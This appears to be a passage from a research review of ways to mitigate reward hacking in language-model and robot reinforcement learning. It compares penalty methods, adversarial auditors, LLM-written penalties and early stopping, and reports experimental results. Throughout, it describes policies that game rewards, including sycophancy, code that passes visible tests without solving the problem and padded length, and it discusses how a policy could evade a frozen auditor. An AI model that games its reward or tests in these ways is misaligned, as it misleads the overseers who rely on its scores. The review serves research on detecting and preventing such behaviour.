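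The later paper *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general approach. In its experiments, policies trained on adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their responses.

Retraining corrects errors in the reward model's scores that a penalty leaves in place. But Adv-RM finds its examples through disagreement between reward models, so it can miss bad responses that all of them overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Two rounds without a successful attack therefore show that this search no longer finds exploits, but the reward models may still share errors.

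### Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates from reward models, leaves out policy training by design. Research on simulated robots, however, has tested such estimates on the data that exploitation produces.

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones in the real environment. One approach uses these records to train a model that predicts what each action will lead to, then trains the policy inside that model. The policy may find actions that work only because the model is wrong. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtract λ·u(s,a) from the reward, where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s. They prove that if u is never smaller than the real error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return never exceeds its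 real return.

The same reasoning shows what an encoder-distance penalty would need in order to be safe. Suppose the learned reward r and the true quality q are on the same scale, and every response satisfies

r(x,y) − q(x,y) ≤ λ·d(E(x,y)).

If the reward model never overrates a response by more than λd, the penalized reward r − λd is never greater than the true quality q. A policy with an average penalized reward of 3 then has an average true quality of at least 3. A typical-looking exploit breaks this condition because its distance d is small and the reward model overrates it by more than λd. With λ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the condition holds only if the reward model overrates the response by at most 0.05.

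MOPO's practical version is not guaranteed to meet its own condition. Its estimate is the largest amount of noise that any member of an ensemble predicts, which Yu and colleagues say "lacks theoretical guarantees". It still scored higher than the same kind of training without a penalty on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. On the twelfth, it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested several penalties on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first measured how well each penalty ranked the model's errors on datasets from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They replayed these policies' actions in the real simulator to find the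 model's true errors. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the error, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
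| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Exploitation lowered the correlation for every penalty on HalfCheetah but made little difference on Hopper. Even the lower correlations are useful. But the exploiting policies had trained without a penalty, so their training did not favour errors with low uncertainty. The models also learned from simulator outcomes, so the ensemble members had no bias from human judgement to share. Both differences make detecting errors easier in this test than in RLHF with a penalty.

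Lu and colleagues also found that disagreement detected the model's errors better than it detected distance from the recorded data. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for detecting the 10% of points farthest from the data. The model was sometimes accurate far from the data, and the researchers suggest that penalizing disagreement may work partly because policies can use such regions. A penalty on distance alone would discourage policies from using them, just as an encoder-distance penalty discourages good but unusual answers.

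### An ensemble compared with an unrelated encoder

A frozen encoder never learned from the human comparisons, so its distances may still help detect a habit that those comparisons have led every reward model to overrate. However, distance contains less information about reward. It rises with any change that the encoder represents, whether or not the change matters to the reward, while disagreement is in the same units as the reward and rises only when a change in the text affects the reward models' scores differently. The table compares distance and disagreement, and its entries are inferences except where it names a source.

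| Response | Disagreement in an ensemble | Distance in a sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Text without punctuation that one reward model overrates | High, if other members score it low, as in Bukharin and colleagues' attack | Probably low |
| Reply in list form | Probably low, going by Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation | Probably low if ordinary replies include lists |
| Confident false claim that human raters tend to miss | Probably low | Usually low |
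| Repetitive text that all members overrate | Low | Probably high if repetition dominates the response |
| Good answer on a rare subject | Low if the members generalize well | Probably high |

Using both scores would catch more exploits than using either alone. If each missed 30% of possible exploits and the misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. But the misses are unlikely to be independent for exploits that use lists or confident claims, which are common in ordinary text and so appear in both the reward models' training comparisons and the encoder's reference set.

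Adding an encoder also does not reveal which responses the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be identified from the members' scores alone. The scores would be the same if true quality were q and the shared error were e, or if quality were q + h and the error were e − h. The encoder's distances would also be the same, because they depend only on the text. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge is not enough, because noise in its ratings can't be distinguished from an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

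## Alternatives to a fixed distance penalty

Adding more reward models or encoders cannot remove an error that they all share. Other safeguards limit how far the policy's probabilities can move, or respond to new kinds of reward hacking as they appear. They help here only if they work on exploits that look normal to the encoder.

### Ruling out unfamiliar tokens

Dai and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on responses with unfamiliar tokens, and used this result to design a training method called behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO). Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its own training data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability, given the text before it, is above a small threshold (0.0001 in the main experiments).

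PPO trains a separate network to estimate the value of a partly written response, meaning the reward it will eventually earn. BSPO changes the value of writing token a after text s:

Q(s,a) = the usual estimate, if β(a|s) > 0.0001

Q(s,a) = Q_min, otherwise.

Here β is the predicted probability, and Q_min is lower than any value a response could have. Training therefore makes unsupported tokens rarer. Once the policy stops using them, BSPO no longer affects the values of the remaining tokens. A distance penalty, by contrast, keeps pulling every response towards the centre of the reference set.

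In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against smaller reward models of three sizes and scored its responses with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, the gold score rose along with the learned reward at every reward model size, while most of the five other methods overoptimized. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared responses from policies at two points in training with those of the starting model.

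| Training method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO can catch some exploits that an encoder misses. It checks every token, so nonsense at the end of a long answer still counts in full. A single word that does not fit its context may also be unsupported, even if it barely changes the encoder's vector. The policy that put "galactic" in almost every story might have broken the rule this way.

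However, most exploits that look typical use familiar tokens. In an instruction about a study drug, "withhold" and "administer" would probably both be well above the threshold, as would most wrong digits in a number. BSPO also doesn't account for how often a habit occurs, so if "Okay" is a supported opening, the policy can use it in every reply. The reward model misranked about a quarter of supported pairs, which leaves many errors within the permitted text.

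Quality improved more slowly when the threshold was 0.001, which may have ruled out acceptable tokens, and when it was 0.0000001, which may have let too many bad ones through.

### Limiting changes in probability

A limit on the policy's probabilities can control how often a habit occurs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

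χ² = 𝔼[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1,

where the average is over responses from the trained policy. This divergence grows much faster than KL when the policy favours responses that were rare under the starting model.

Their theorem assumes that the learned reward and true quality have a positive correlation c across the starting model's responses. Let G be the policy's gain in average learned reward, in standard deviations of the starting model's rewards. The gain in true quality, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

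(1/c)·[G − √((1 − c²)·χ²)].

The theorem also requires that the policy give only responses that the starting model could give. It makes no assumption about how typical a response looks, so it covers exploits whose responses have ordinary encoder vectors.

For example, suppose 1% of the starting model's replies have a certain habit, and those replies score one standard deviation higher than the rest. If training raises the share to 60% and changes nothing else, G is 0.59 and χ² is about 35. With c = 0.8, the term subtracted for divergence is 3.56, six times the gain. Training with the theorem's penalty weight would therefore keep the policy from adopting the habit, even if an encoder detected nothing unusual, but it would also keep the policy from adopting a good habit with the same numbers.

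The guarantee becomes useless for large changes. Because χ² is at least e^KL − 1, a policy 10 nats from the starting model has a χ² of at least 22,000. With c = 0.8, the bound is then positive only if the learned reward has risen by at least 89 standard deviations. Developers can lower the penalty weight to let training go further, but they then lose the guarantee, and already common habits become the easiest to exploit. Raising a habit from 30% to 90% of replies gives √χ² = 1.3, compared with 5.9 for the rise from 1% to 60%.

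The researchers also prove that the bound can fail to detect real improvement. In some cases, no permitted policy has a positive bound even though a policy improves both the learned reward and true quality.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty in RLHF, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. The starting model scored 16.37, and a policy trained with no penalty scored 9.16. Across five runs, the best KL penalty reached 16.81 (standard deviation 0.27) and the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 (standard deviation 0.07). The chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results but only slightly higher quality. The researchers also found that a policy could hack the larger reward model with enough optimization, so an exploit that both reward models overrate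 would have counted as an improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak and derive the worst true quality that the correlation allows:

c·G − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − G²).

In the habit example, this gives a loss of at most 3.1 standard deviations instead of 3.7. Policies trained to maximize this bound had better worst-case results than those trained with the original method. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, G² > (1 − c²)·χ², so the new bound does not show that any additional policy is an improvement. It also relies on the same assumption about responses the starting model could not give.

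Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the divergence in four simulated environments outside RLHF, including traffic control and insulin dosing. They trained a classifier to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and kept retraining it as the policy changed. The resulting policies improved on the base policy in all four environments. A developer could train a similar classifier on a sentence encoder's vectors. Unlike a distance penalty, this classifier could detect responses clustering in one part of the ordinary region, but it could not detect differences that the vectors don't capture.

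### Writing new penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues have a language model look for reward hacking while the policy trains. Every five steps in their method, Dynalize, a large model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their rewards and which ones training is reinforcing. If it finds a harmful pattern in the reinforced responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description, which becomes a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new response against all the current penalties, and the policy receives

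r(x,y) − 0.5·(number of penalties that apply).

Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

This method can catch exploits that look typical because the models read the text instead of measuring a distance. In the counselling task, it produced penalties for asking several questions at once, offering the patient a list of options, and giving unrequested explanations of psychology. A sentence encoder would probably place such replies close to ordinary counselling.

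The benchmark scores below are from MindEval, out of 6, for counselling and from EQ-Bench Creative Writing, out of 100, for short stories.

| Task and training | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Short stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in the counselling runs, Dynalize's average learned reward was slightly lower than that of training on the reward model alone (0.92 versus 1.00), but its benchmark score was much better. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. However, two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings gave Dynalize a lead at least as large.

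The penalties did not eliminate the habits they described. At the end of training, counselling replies still triggered almost two of the 20 penalties on average, compared with more than four for replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs, roughly half as many as in the original training data, that contrasted good replies with replies showing the discovered habits. The new and old reward models were about equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.6% and 78.5%. A policy trained on the new model alone still improved on MindEval and then got worse, mostly through habits that had not appeared before. Correcting known faults mainly led the policy to others, whereas Adv-RM's retraining had delayed the decline in quality.

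The researchers acknowledge that Dynalize "cannot preemptively prevent hacking from occurring". The "Okay" habit, for example, spread as usual until a penalty covered it. Sampling adds to the delay. If a habit appears independently in 1% of responses, a sample of 32 has about a 4% chance of containing it under at least two prompts. Detecting it would then take about 25 rounds on average, or 125 training steps, even if the model always recognized the habit. At 5% of responses, the chance rises to 47%.

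Dynalize also relies on language models to recognize errors, so it would not penalize a confident error that looks correct to both the model that writes the penalties and the model that applies them. Judging takes a lot of compute because the model that applies the penalties is about as large as the policy and reads all 512 responses at each step, more than 100,000 over a full run.

### Training a detector against an adversary

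Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector before the main run. One language model learns to get high rewards for bad responses while avoiding detection, and a small network, the auditor, learns to recognize those responses from the reward model's internal features. Ordinary RLHF then uses the reward

r(x,y)·A(x,y)^γ,

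where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula suits only positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed with it, and code gaming is passing the visible tests without solving the problem.

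| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the adversary's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor also kept most of the benefits of training. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for PPO, and the share of coding problems solved on hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%.

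The sycophancy result is the most relevant because agreeing with the user often barely changes an answer's topic or wording. The auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy that PPO had caused, and it did better than retraining the reward model on the same adversary's responses. The reward model's features therefore contained information about the exploit that the reward did not reflect.

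The auditor's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.70 when Beigi and colleagues kept its encoder frozen instead of letting it learn from examples. Sycophancy rose to 47.8% and code gaming to 42.6%, close to the result with a KL penalty. This is some of the best evidence that a frozen representation is a handicap, but it concerns features from a reward model, not a general-purpose sentence encoder.

Like robust image detectors, the auditor worked best on the kind of attack it was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy also detected excessive length well, but its AUROC for code gaming was only 0.58. The researchers warn that the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data. For example, it may miss a false claim that human raters tended to prefer.

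The auditor also stays frozen while the final policy trains, so the policy could in principle learn to evade it. Beigi and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a model meant to evade it should withstand ordinary RLHF. Their results support this for the runs they tried, though code gaming was still almost five times as common after RLHF as before.

The auditor does moderate harm to good responses. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine high-reward responses, and genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward on average. These error rates are too low to fit an AUROC of 0.82, so the two results must come from different examples. The auditor could make more errors in practice.

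The auditor adds little computation to each response, because it has at most 50 million parameters and uses features that the reward model has already computed. Training it is harder. The full procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs and needed several measures to keep the adversary and the auditor evenly matched. Omitting only the initial warm-up period raised code gaming from 18.4% to 25.5%.

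### Several encoders, and one held back

A simpler alternative is to keep the distance penalty but average it over several encoders. No one appears to have tested this in RLHF. Semantic collisions transfer poorly between encoders, which suggests that averaging would help against exploits of one encoder's quirks. It would help less with negation and wrong numbers, which most of the encoders in the earlier comparisons handled badly.

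In the two-feature model with β = 0.1, λ = 1 and an encoder that registers only the improvement, true quality was −4.52. If a second encoder registers only the exploit and each encoder's penalty gets half the weight, both features have a mean of 0.91 and true quality is 0.45. The second encoder prevents the harm, but raising β to 1.1 and using no encoder would give the same means. Several encoders are better than a stronger KL penalty only if together they are more sensitive to exploits than to improvements.

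A developer could also leave one encoder out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. If the average distance stayed low in the training encoder but rose in the held-out one, the policy would probably be exploiting something specific to the training encoder. Materzok made a similar check by comparing stories in an encoder that played no part in training. There seems to be no published test of whether a held-out encoder gives early warning of reward hacking. This method would miss any exploit that kept the distance low in both encoders, much as Borji's second image detector, built on the same network as the first, missed the adaptive attacks.

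Held-out measures of quality have worked better. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, all three language-model judges detected the decline while the learned reward was still rising.

### Updating the reference set

A distance penalty with a fixed reference set penalizes good answers that are unlike those in the set. Updating the set with new answers could correct this, but if they come from the policy, the penalty will gradually treat the policy's exploits as normal.

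The two-feature model gives a simple example. Suppose the encoder registers only the exploit b, and the developer repeatedly moves the centre of the reference set to the policy's latest mean. If that mean is m, the next round of training moves it to

(1 + 2λm)/(β + 2λ).

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the exploit starts at 0.48, reaches about 5 after 14 rounds, and eventually approaches 10, its level with no encoder penalty. So the encoder penalty only slows the exploit. If the developer also replaced the starting model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, the exploit would have no upper limit.

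Adding only answers that people have checked would avoid this drift and still allow good new styles. But it would require regular human review, and reviewers might approve the same persuasive errors that misled the original raters. No experiment appears to have tested either kind of update with an encoder-distance penalty.

### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no new penalty, but it works only if some measure shows when quality starts to fall. MOP can show this when hacked responses become outliers. It would miss an exploit that stayed among ordinary responses, so a developer would also need to evaluate the answers themselves, for example with a benchmark or human ratings.

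Even well-timed early stopping can lose a lot of quality. In both of Baldo and colleagues' tasks, the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone scored below the final Dynalize policy. In Dai and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, stopping PPO at the better of the two points would have barely improved on the starting model.
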